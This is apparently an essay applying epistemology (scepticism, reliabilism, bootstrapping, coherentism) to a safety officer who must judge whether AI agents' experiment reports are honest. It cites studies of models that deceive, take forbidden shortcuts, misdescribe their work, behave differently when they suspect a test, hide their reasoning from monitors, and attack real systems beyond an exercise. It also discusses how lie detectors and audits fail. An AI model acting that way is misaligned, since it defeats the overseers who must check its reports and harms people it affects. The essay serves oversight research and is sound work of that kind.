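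Other researchers have tested smaller parts of the problem on existing models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Several techniques made the models' answers more truthful, but none removed every falsehood. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

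That is encouraging, but a model that censors one topic may not try to protect the lie when asked about it. Detectors do worse on models trained to hide something. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested detectors that read a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to its answers. They were typically 81% to 85% accurate on models that had only been told to lie, but 50% to 65% accurate on models trained to lie. Guessing would score 50%. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

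Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool in an audit, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also point out that testing a lie detector is circular, because researchers need a model they know is lying, which requires some other way of detecting its lies.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity. Probes fitted only to cases without deception got the deceptive cases almost exactly backwards, while probes fitted to a mixture of both kinds got them all right. The model's internal activity still contained the truth, but finding it took examples of deception for which people already knew the answer. An overseer who has never caught the agents lying has no such examples. Examples from other models might not help either, since detectors often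 fail on unfamiliar types of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that this happens especially when nothing in the transcript gives the lie away.

Some researchers are trying to train honesty in directly, as Christiano and colleagues had wanted. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, told a model during training how easily its evaluator could be swayed, and after training told it that the evaluator couldn't be swayed. On one-digit sums, the model went from agreeing with a user's wrong answer 48% of the time to 22%, although three of the nine training runs failed. Anyone can check these sums, which makes them very different from the vault case.

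### Replies that deny the sceptic's premises

The sceptic's argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. In 1939, G. E. Moore held up his hand and said that here was a hand. He was surer of that than of any philosophical premise, so he argued in reverse that, because he had hands, he was not the victim of a grand illusion. An officer can't argue in the same way that experiment 412 worked and so the agents didn't fake the report, because the officer, unlike Moore, learned the supposed fact from the suspected deceivers. Moore's reply suits only the ten experiments that the officer has repeated.

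Crispin Wright replies more cautiously that we have no evidence against the demon but are entitled to assume there isn't one, because otherwise we couldn't justifiably believe anything. But the officer can suspend judgment about 990 experiments and still hold justified beliefs about the other ten, the laboratory and the rest of the world, so they don't have to trust the agents.

Fred Dretske rejected closure. In his example, you see striped animals in a zoo pen marked "Zebras", and you seem to know that they are zebras. But you haven't checked that they aren't cleverly painted mules, which would look just the same. Dretske concluded that you can know they are zebras without knowing that they aren't painted mules, because you need to rule out only the *relevant* alternatives, and painted mules aren't usually relevant. David Lewis agreed that we may properly ignore far-fetched possibilities,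 but he thought that which ones we may ignore depends on context, and that we can't properly ignore a possibility once we are paying attention to it.

The officer must still consider deception under both versions. Zoos have little reason to paint mules, but training can give agents a reason to make failures look like successes, and the write-ups in Epoch AI's test show that models sometimes mislead. A 5% chance of deception is relevant by any reasonable standard. On Lewis's account, the officer can't ignore the possibility anyway, because the officer's job is to pay attention to it.

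Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge also gives up closure. He held that you know something only if your belief is *sensitive*, meaning that you wouldn't hold it if it were false. Your belief that you have hands passes this test because you would have noticed if you had lost them in an accident, but your belief that you aren't a brain in a vat fails because a brain in a vat would believe the same.

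Nozick's test has the odd implication that the officer can know the experiments' results without knowing that the agents aren't perfect deceivers. Suppose the agents are honest. If experiment 412 had failed, they would have said so, and the officer would have believed them. The officer therefore knows that it worked, and knows the other results by the same reasoning. But the officer doesn't know that the agents aren't perfect deceivers, because the officer would still believe this if they were. This might satisfy a researcher who only wants the results, but the officer has to vouch for the agents, which requires the knowledge that Nozick's theory rules out.

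Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard prefer a condition called *safety*. A belief is safe if you couldn't easily have held it, on the same basis, and been wrong. Your belief that you aren't a brain in a vat is safe because the world would have to be very different for you to be one. This is a promising reply to Descartes, but it may not carry over to AI agents, because a slightly different scoring rule in training might have been enough to make their reports misleading. If the agents' honesty is robust, the officer's trust is safe, but the officer can't establish that it is robust by reading what they write.

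Even safety may be the wrong test for knowledge. In a case that Comesaña and Klein discuss, you ask a woman at a crossroads the way to a Halloween party, and she correctly sends you left. You had nearly come disguised as Michael, whom the host wants to avoid. If you had, the woman would have given you the same directions and then phoned the host, who would have moved the party. You could easily have been wrong, yet you seem to know where the party is. Similarly, an agent might report honestly this week only because it mistakes the work for a test. The officer's beliefs about the results would be true and could easily have been false, but it is much harder to say that the officer knows the results.

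### Whether honesty is the better explanation

Jonathan Vogel accepts that the vat and the real world would produce the same experiences, but argues that the real world explains them better. If a ball looks round and rolls, the simplest explanation is that it's round. The vat's computer would need a stand-in for the ball and extra rules to make the stand-in behave as if it were round. We often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same evidence, so it seems fair to do the same here.

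Vogel's argument could justify the officer starting with a 5% suspicion of deception rather than 50%, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. An honest agent only has to record what happened, while a deceiver has to know what happened and also invent a consistent alternative. But honesty isn't always the simpler hypothesis for a trained system. "Write what the reader will approve of" is a short rule that fits the training data at least as well as "write what is true", and may fit it better where readers make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues could find no guarantee that training would favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

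### Whether a lifelong victim is wrong about anything

Hilary Putnam attacked the vat story by arguing that words get part of their meaning from the things speakers have dealt with. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. When people there say "water", they mean their liquid, not ours. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has never come across a hand, so its word "hand" likewise means whatever in the computer gives it experiences of hands. It does have that, so its belief that it has hands is true.

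David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about simulated worlds. He argues that a spoon in a simulation is a real spoon, made of bits rather than atoms. People who had always lived in a simulation would be wrong about what the world is ultimately made of, but right about most everyday things.

Critics doubt that this answers the sceptic. Avnur objects in *Veridicalism and Scepticism* that it gives us no more substantive knowledge of the external world than we had before. In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider accepts that simulated objects are real, but imagines a superintelligent AI that builds a world with a fake history and misleading laws of nature. Its inhabitants would be wrong about their past even though they were right about ordinary objects such as spoons.

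The dispute about lifelong victims doesn't apply to the officer, who learned what "experiment" and "failed" mean from teachers, colleagues and equipment, long before any agent wrote a report. A report that a failed experiment worked is therefore false in the ordinary sense, and so is the officer's belief. Putnam's reply could apply only to people who had learned their words from the reports. A new recruit for whom "verified" had always meant "approved by the auditing agent" would correctly believe that the results were verified, even though the experiments had failed.

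### What a perfect deceiver would have to do

None of these replies would let the officer clear the agents of deception using their reports alone. But the sceptic's argument holds only if the deceiver never slips and controls all of the victim's evidence, and the agents may not meet these conditions.

Suppose deceptive agents give themselves away in one report out of 1,000, with a slip that the officer would notice and honest agents would never make. Deceptive agents would then have a 37% chance of getting through a week's 1,000 reports undetected, and about a 2% chance of getting through four weeks. If four weeks pass without a slip, the officer's suspicion should fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

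That calculation assumes the officer knows how often deceptive agents slip. Suppose that in 40 of the 50 bad laboratories the agents slip now and then, and in the other ten they never do. In time the 40 will give themselves away, leaving 960 laboratories with clean records, ten of which still have deceptive agents. An officer whose laboratory has a clean record should therefore keep a suspicion of about 1%, however long the record grows. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *1% Skepticism*, defends a similar attitude to life in general, with about 99% confidence that the world is roughly as it seems and 1% that some radical sceptical story is true. But the officer's figure depends on how capable the agents are. If the agents were better and never slipped in 30 of the 50 bad laboratories, the same clean record would leave a suspicion of about 3%.

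To get below that level, the officer needs evidence that the agents don't control. Descartes could have none, because his demon could interfere with everything he saw and remembered. The officer's problem is more limited. The agents write the logs, summaries and audits, but they don't control the officer's memories or the results of an experiment that the officer repeats without their help, so even agents that make no mistakes in their records could be caught. In the story of the vault, the owners see only the camera's images because Christiano and colleagues set it up that way, but real owners could open the door and take the diamond to a jeweller.

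## The reliabilist view: trust depends on how well the process works

Reliabilists think the officer can have justified beliefs without meeting the sceptic's demand to rule out perfect deceivers before trusting the agents. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, looked at bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. These have little in common except that they often lead to false beliefs, while sight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this theory *process reliabilism*.

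A reliable process can go wrong, so a justified belief can be false. Justification comes in degrees. If you see a mountain goat from 30 yards away, you are more justified in believing that it's a goat than if you glimpse it on a distant ridge. Goldman also held that a belief can be justified even if the person doesn't know that it is or can't say why. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence years ago can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence.

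On Goldman's theory, officers in the 950 honest laboratories of our imaginary 1,000 are justified in believing the reports, because the reports are mostly true. They don't need to refute any demon first. Officers in the other 50 who do exactly the same have unjustified beliefs. The sceptic is right that officers can't tell from their files which group they are in, but on this theory the 950 don't need to know that for their beliefs to be justified.

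On the reliabilist view, each officer's trust in the reports is justified if the reporting process is reliable. An officer deciding whether to act on the reports still has to find out whether the process is reliable.

### Careful reading of a false log

Even perfect reasoning can't reliably reach true conclusions from false premises. Goldman therefore required only that processes that work on earlier beliefs be *conditionally reliable*, meaning they mostly give true outputs when their inputs are true. But the inputs must be justified too, so the whole history of the belief has to be sound. Goldman considered a weaker standard that applies only to the final stage, but thought it was too weak for knowledge.

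The officer's final stage is probably the most reliable part of the process. Suppose that the logs are accurate for 80% of experiments, that the summaries match the logs 99% of the time, and that the officer reads the summaries correctly 99% of the time. The officer will be right in roughly 78% of cases. Perfect summaries and perfect reading would raise that only to 80%. An auditor that compares summaries with logs can make the summaries more accurate, but not the logs.

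In 1979 Goldman counted only what happens inside the believer's head as part of the process that forms a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Sanford Goldberg has since argued that when we believe something on a speaker's word, the speaker's reliability also counts. Goldberg's version fits an overseer better, because most of what could go wrong happens before the evidence reaches the overseer.

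### Signs that an algorithm is reliable

Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but BonJour thought Norman clearly wasn't justified in holding it. An officer who trusts honest agents for no particular reason is rather like Norman. The officer will usually be right, but couldn't explain why they signed off on the week's results.

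*Computational reliabilism* tries to supply the missing reasons. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. On this view, we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and we judge its reliability by signs outside it, which Durán calls *reliability indicators*. Nobody has to explain how the algorithm reached a particular answer. Durán compares it to a microscope, which we trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users have training, and other scientists can reject a bad observation. He sorts the indicators into three types:

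| Type of indicator | What it covers | Possible example at the officer's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error handling, validation against known data, the history of similar methods | An auditing agent's score on reports with known errors |
| Scientific practice | How well the algorithm reflects established knowledge, and the skill of the experts behind it | Engineers who understand the experiments decide what the agents must log |
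| Social scrutiny | Debate, testing and replication by scientists and others | Another laboratory repeats a result |

Durán argues that high accuracy alone doesn't justify believing an algorithm's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos, some of which showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. But crime depends on laws and social conditions, and Durán argues that without any connection to them, a match between a face and a label doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal. He adds that it would be circular for Wu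 and Zhang to use the network's own workings to supply that justification.

An algorithm may also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgment.

Computational reliabilism gives the officer a sensible list of indicators to look for, but Durán doesn't say how to weigh them when they conflict, and he doesn't claim that any set of them guarantees reliability. AI agents can also now produce many of the indicators themselves, which is a bigger problem for the officer. They write validation tests and documentation, and the 936 agents in Maier's experiment reviewed one another's papers.

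A person and an AI system show *complementarity* when they make fewer errors on a task together than either would alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) propose treating past cases of complementarity as one indicator, among others, that the team is reliable at that task.

Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such a record. Someone has to know the right answers to compile it, so it becomes available only after the decisions, and it may no longer apply once the AI system is updated. It also shows only how well the team does relative to the person or the AI alone. If the person is wrong 60% of the time, the AI 55% and the team 50%, the team has achieved complementarity but is still no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Our officer learns the right answer for only ten experiments a week,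 so a full year's record would cover 520.

### Whether a deceived officer is justified

In the 1980s Stewart Cohen and several other philosophers used Descartes' demon to argue against reliabilism. Suppose a demon gives some people exactly the same experiences as ours. Their senses are unreliable, so reliabilism implies that their beliefs are unjustified. This seems harsh, because they have the same evidence as us and reason from it just as well. Philosophers call this the *new evil demon problem*. The officers in the 50 bad laboratories could raise the same objection, since they may have been just as careful as those in the other 950.

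Goldman had already suggested a possible solution when he discussed a benevolent demon that makes wishful thinking come true. We could judge a process by how well it works in an environment that nobody is manipulating. Human eyesight works well there, so the deceiving demon's victims would be justified in trusting it. A more recent version judges a process by how it performs under normal conditions. Neither version helps an overseer much, because the overseer needs to find out whether someone is manipulating the evidence and can't assume that nobody is. It's also hard to say which conditions are normal for an agent that the laboratory uses for only a few months.

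Another reply explains our sympathy for the victims without endorsing it, by suggesting that people keep a mental list of processes they have found reliable and call a belief justified if a process on the list produced it. Seeing is on everyone's list, so we approve of the victims' beliefs even when we know about the demon. This may also explain some misplaced trust in AI reports. Most people's list includes reading a competent colleague's report, and a fluent, well-organised AI report looks much like one.

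Some reliabilists accept that the victims' beliefs are unjustified but say that nobody should blame the victims for holding them. This reply fits oversight best, because an inquiry after an accident would have to decide separately whether the officer acted reasonably and whether the laboratory should have relied on the reports.

The officer may still be to blame. Goldman added a condition to his theory, roughly that a belief isn't justified if the believer had another reliable process available and would have given up the belief after using it. Critics have found counterexamples to the exact wording, but the idea is reasonable. A demon's victim has no other process to use, whereas the officer can repeat ten experiments. If repeating them would have exposed the deception, an officer who didn't do so isn't excused by how perfect the files looked.

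### Which process the officer should rate

Reliability belongs to types of process, because a single event doesn't have a success rate. But every event belongs to many types. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the example of Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. We could classify his process as perception, as vision, or as vision of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each type has its own success rate, and reliabilists need a way to choose among them. This is the *generality problem*, which Goldman had noticed in 1979.

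The choice can greatly change the officer's answer. Suppose a model writes accurate reports 99% of the time when it thinks someone is testing it, and 70% of the time when it thinks nobody is. Evaluators have tested it on 10,000 reports, and the officer gets 1,000 a week that it writes believing nobody is testing it. If we pool the tested reports with one week of the officer's as "reports by this model", about 96% are accurate. Another 10,000 tests would raise the pooled figure to almost 98%, but the officer's reports would still be only 70% accurate.

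Some philosophers reply that we should classify a process as ordinary people would. Psychologists have found that people largely agree on how to name things, preferring "dog" to "animal" or "labrador", and Martin Jönsson found similar agreement in experiments on how people describe the way someone formed a belief. But most people would probably say that the officer "read a report", which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

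James Beebe's answer is more useful here. He starts with the general procedure that produced a belief and divides it until further division would not change the success rate. Jack Lyons similarly counts any psychological factor that affects the process in a regular way, as lighting affects vision. If a model reports differently because it suspects it is being tested, both approaches would put tested and unobserved reports into separate types. The officer would then know where to divide the reports, but would still need evidence about unobserved reports to know how accurate each type is.

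Averages can hide other differences in reliability too. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) discusses agents that review their own conclusions, and argues that we can't infer from a reviewer's general reliability how reliable it is when it disagrees with the conclusion under review. Suppose a reviewer is right about 950 of 1,000 conclusions, but rejects 60 of them and is wrong about 40 of those. It would be right 95% of the time overall, but only 33% of the time when it rejects a conclusion, which is when its verdict changes the result.

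### What models do when they suspect a test

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published evidence about this from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals it should.

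This finding means that the evaluators saw very little of what Mythos 5.2 does when it isn't considering that it might be in a test. We can't infer that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or that its reports in ordinary use are false. A model can notice a test and do what it would have done anyway. We would also need to know how often it suspects a test during real work, because if it does so nearly always, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

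Suppose a bad model misreports in one out of ten runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, it would get through 100 test runs without misreporting only about three times in 100,000. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would get through all 100 about 67% of the time. In the second case, a clean result should lower the officer's suspicion only from 5% to about 3.4%, because nearly all the information comes from the few runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test.

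Evaluators may not be able to pick out those runs by reading what the model writes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest solved by the best earlier model would take about 6. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. There were no figures on how often models do this in real use. Still, a model that can reason without writing might suspect a test and never mention it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings,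 that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Better evidence would come from changing only whether the model thinks it is in a test. The blogger peralice (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. When peralice added one line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

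These results come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Results like these should still worry the officer, because a laboratory that announced its tests would have measured 7% and might have seen 34% in use. Some of the cheating also extended to the reports. Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged it, because its explanations looked honest.

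cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice or action in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, since an overseer would need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct the test results. We can't combine the 43% with UK AISI's 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

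Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network while connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who had relied on those answers would have expected it not to attack.

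Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the scenario wasn't real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found no confirmed case of any of the four models it tested sabotaging safety research while working as a coding assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. In similar work on newer models, UK AISI warned that test awareness and the small number of scenarios limit what such results can show.

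According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the incident. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests the models recognise, so more of those tests won't settle the question.

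### When a source certifies itself

An overseer who can't see what the agents do when unobserved might have another AI system check the agents' past work, and then rely on the record. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar case, in which a driver called Roxanne believes her petrol gauge without any particular reason to think it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. It is a problem for reliabilism because, if the gauge does work, every step she takes is reliable, so by reliabilist standards her conclusion should be justified.

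Now suppose that an AI auditor compares the week's 1,000 reports with the logs, finds no mismatch and declares a perfect record. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. The report on experiment 412 states that the experiment worked.
2. The log of experiment 412 states that it worked.
3. So the experiment worked.
4. So the report was correct.
5. The other 999 reports were correct by the same reasoning, so the agents have a perfect record.
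6. So the officer can trust next week's reports.

Steps 1 and 2 are real observations about two documents. Step 3 adds no evidence. There the auditor treats the log as if it were the experiment, although the agents under suspicion wrote the log. Step 4 depends on step 3, and step 5 repeats the mistake 999 times. The auditor has shown that the reports match the logs, which is much weaker than showing a perfect record.

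A clean audit is still some evidence of honesty. Suppose that in 30 of the 50 bad laboratories the agents keep honest logs and falsify only the reports, while in the other 20 they falsify both. A competent audit will expose the 30. That leaves 970 laboratories with clean audits, 20 of them bad, so the officer's estimate of the chance that one of these laboratories is bad should fall from 5% to about 2%. A second audit of the same kind would leave the estimate at 2%, because the 20 bad laboratories would pass again.

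William Alston called this kind of reasoning *epistemically circular* and pointed out that we can't entirely avoid it. We check what we saw by looking again or touching it, and all our evidence that the senses are reliable ultimately comes from the senses. Crystal-ball gazers could defend their practice in the same way, so passing such a test doesn't distinguish a good source from a bad one. Cohen showed that the problem affects any theory, reliabilist or not, that lets us rely on a source before we have reason to think it reliable. James Van Cleve has argued that theories which forbid such reliance lead to widespread scepticism.

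The officer doesn't face that dilemma, because people can check AI agents without relying on them, whereas any check on human perception has to use human perception.

Some philosophers suggest that Roxanne's reasoning fails because it is a *no-lose investigation*, one that could never have counted against her conclusion. She checked the gauge's readings only against themselves, so she would have found no errors however badly it worked. Similarly, the AI auditor's comparison could have revealed a careless report, but not a false log that the report faithfully copied. Jonathan Weisberg suggests instead that the fault lies in the intermediate conclusions. "The report and the log both state that the experiment worked" is weak evidence that the agents are reliable. "The report states that the experiment worked, and it did" is much stronger evidence. Once the second statement replaces the first,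 the final conclusion looks better supported than the original evidence allows.

The same replacement happens in software. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes systems that treat any tool's output as an observation, even when the tool is another language model. In one example, an analyst agent recommends giving a task priority, and a validator agent replies that the analysis is correct. The system files the reply as evidence and marks the recommendation "validated", although neither agent has observed anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*, because a weakly supported statement gains a higher status merely by passing through a trusted channel.

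Their solution is to label tools by what they do. Sensors and database queries may supply observations, and programs that sort or filter may process them, but a language model's output never counts as an observation, however good the model is. They also prove a "theorem of inevitable self-licensing", which holds that systems without such labels cannot avoid circular support. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, mainly that the system treats model output as observation. The warning is still useful because many systems are built that way.

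The labels would not be enough to protect the officer. A query that fetches a log from a database counts as an observation, but an agent wrote the log, so the laundering would happen before the query. The rule is also too strict about language models. An AI checker's approval of a paper is evidence if the checker has caught nearly all the errors that people already knew about in similar papers.

Training can also produce misleading agreement. Agolli considers rewarding an agent whenever its own assessment of its conclusions agrees with them. The agent might learn to reason better or to approve whatever it has concluded, and agreement would rise either way. A negative assessment can still be a reason to look again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Here too, an objection that people can follow up is useful whoever raises it, but Claude's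 approval would be weak evidence that Claude is safe.

Anthropic's search for other cases in which its models had broken into real systems shows how an AI-run check can be partly circular and still informative. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent's help and found three incidents. The agent's search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which was discovered while staff gathered files for the outside evaluator METR. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

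Unlike Roxanne's test, this one could have failed, because Claude might have missed an incident that people already knew about. But the test included only four such incidents, and a search that missed a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time. Incidents that nobody has noticed may also be harder to find than those that somebody has.

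## The coherence view: lies should fail to fit together

An overseer who judges AI agents by their record needs some right answers to check that record against, and the safety officer gets only ten a week. Coherence theorists suggest checking how well the 1,000 reports fit together, which requires no right answers.

*Coherence* is the degree to which reports or beliefs support one another, which takmore than an absence of contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a man called John: he was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank the next day. The claims are coherent because each makes the others more likely. Some philosophers, called *coherentists*, hold that only coherence can justify a belief. The officer can check reports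 for coherence without accepting that theory, as detectives do.

### Why a large lie is hard to maintain

Honest reports fit together without any extra effort because they describe the same events. Suppose that experiment 412 ran for six hours on a certain machine. Its log, the machine's booking record and the report on experiment 413, which had to wait for the machine, will all agree. To fake experiment 412 consistently, agents would have to invent a result and a believable running time, pick a machine that was free, and produce output files of the right size.

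The work of keeping a deception consistent grows faster than the number of reports. Any two reports could contradict each other, and 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, but the deceiver has to know which ones are related. A new question can also connect facts that nobody had connected before. For example, the officer might ask which experiments were running when the cooling failed on Tuesday afternoon. Honest agents can look up the answer, while deceptive agents have to extend their story on the spot and keep the new part consistent with everything else. If each such question has a 2% chance of exposing a contradiction, 100 of them will expose at least one about 87% of the time.

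This is a good practical answer to the sceptic. A perfect deception may be possible, but it takes a lot of work, and the officer can add to that work by asking questions.

The *isolation objection* to coherentism is that a set of claims can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world, as in a good novel. A related objection is that any coherent account could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. Most coherentists respond by giving special weight to claims that are close to experience or that come from separate sources. Separate sources matter because we expect agreement between chapters by one novelist, but would be very surprised if ten strangers independently wrote the same novel.

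### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness's report is weak evidence alone. But they could have told so many different false stories that they would hardly ever tell the same one by chance, so their agreement makes the story very probable. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing one marble at a time from a huge collection and getting the only white one every time.

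Agreement among independent witnesses can be strong evidence even if each of them usually lies. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A single witness who names Smith will be right 20% of the time. If three witnesses independently name Smith, they will be right about 56% of the time. Five will be right about 86% of the time, and ten will be right more than 99% of the time.

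Laurence BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant Norman, used Lewis's witnesses to defend coherentism in 1985. Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour argued that they needed none as long as they were truly independent, because enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. His coherentism depended on this argument, because if reports need some credibility of their own before their agreement counts, coherence can't be the only thing that justifies belief.

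The officer faces the same question in practice. If no single AI report deserves any weight on its own, could 1,000 reports deserve some because they agree?

### Why agreement can't create credibility

It can't if two conditions hold. To prove this, let A be the claim that experiment 412 was safe, and let W₁ and W₂ be the approvals of two reviewers. P(W₁ | A) is the probability that the first reviewer approves given that the experiment was safe, and ¬A means that it wasn't safe.

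1. Each approval is worthless alone. It is equally probable whether or not the experiment was safe, so P(W₁ | A) = P(W₁ | ¬A), and likewise for W₂. Each likelihood ratio is 1.
2. The approvals are conditionally independent, so we can multiply their likelihood ratios.
3. The likelihood ratio of both approvals together is therefore 1 × 1 = 1, and the odds that the experiment was safe stay where they were.

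The same holds for ten reviewers or a million. Michael Huemer proved the result for two witnesses in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. In *Can we trust our memories?* (2004), Olsson and Shogenji call the result Lewis's negative thesis and judge it essentially correct, apart from a slight flaw in how Lewis defined independence.

Many people find this hard to believe, because agreement among independent liars seems too unlikely to be chance. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* sets out an explanation that Tomoji Shogenji gave in 2005. With ten suspects, a witness who lies half the time is not worthless, because if that witness names Smith, the probability of Smith's guilt rises from 10% to 50%. A witness has to lie nine times out of ten to be worthless.

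In a million cases, each with three witnesses of this worthless kind, all three would tell the truth in only 1,000. All three would lie in 729,000, and in one in 81 of those, or 9,000, they would happen to name the same innocent suspect. So when all three agree, they are right in 1,000 cases out of 10,000, or 10%, the same probability as before anyone testified.

BonJour may have meant something weaker. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, reads him as saying that agreement can make a story probable even when each witness is more likely to be wrong than right. The example of witnesses who told the truth 20% of the time showed that this is true. Roche adds that coherentists can accept that a single report makes a claim more probable, and deny only that this is enough to justify believing it. Roche's reading seems to me the fairest way to save BonJour's example, though it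 also grants Lewis's requirement.

Lewis also claimed that agreement among slightly credible witnesses can make their story probable enough to rely on. Olsson and Shogenji find that this depends on the *Principle of Indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The example with ten suspects used this principle by assuming that liars choose at random among the innocent. If every liar instead picked the same scapegoat, three agreeing witnesses who each lie half the time would be right only 50% of the time, compared with 99% if the liars chose at random.

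AI agents may well behave like the witnesses with a scapegoat. If several agents have to fill in a result they never measured, the obvious choice is the one a reader would expect, and agents with similar training will probably arrive at much the same one. They could agree on a false number without communicating.

### Replies that change the conditions

Huemer later withdrew his objection to coherentism. He explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the coherentist can reject the proof's second condition, which was meant to rule out cases in which one witness copies another. To rule those out, it is enough to require the weaker condition that, once the first witness has made a claim, the second is more likely to repeat it if the claim is true than if it is false. Agreement can then support the claim even when neither report does so alone.

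Here is an invented example with two reviewers:

| | Both approve | Only one approves | Neither approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment is safe | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Experiment is unsafe | 25% | 50% | 25% |

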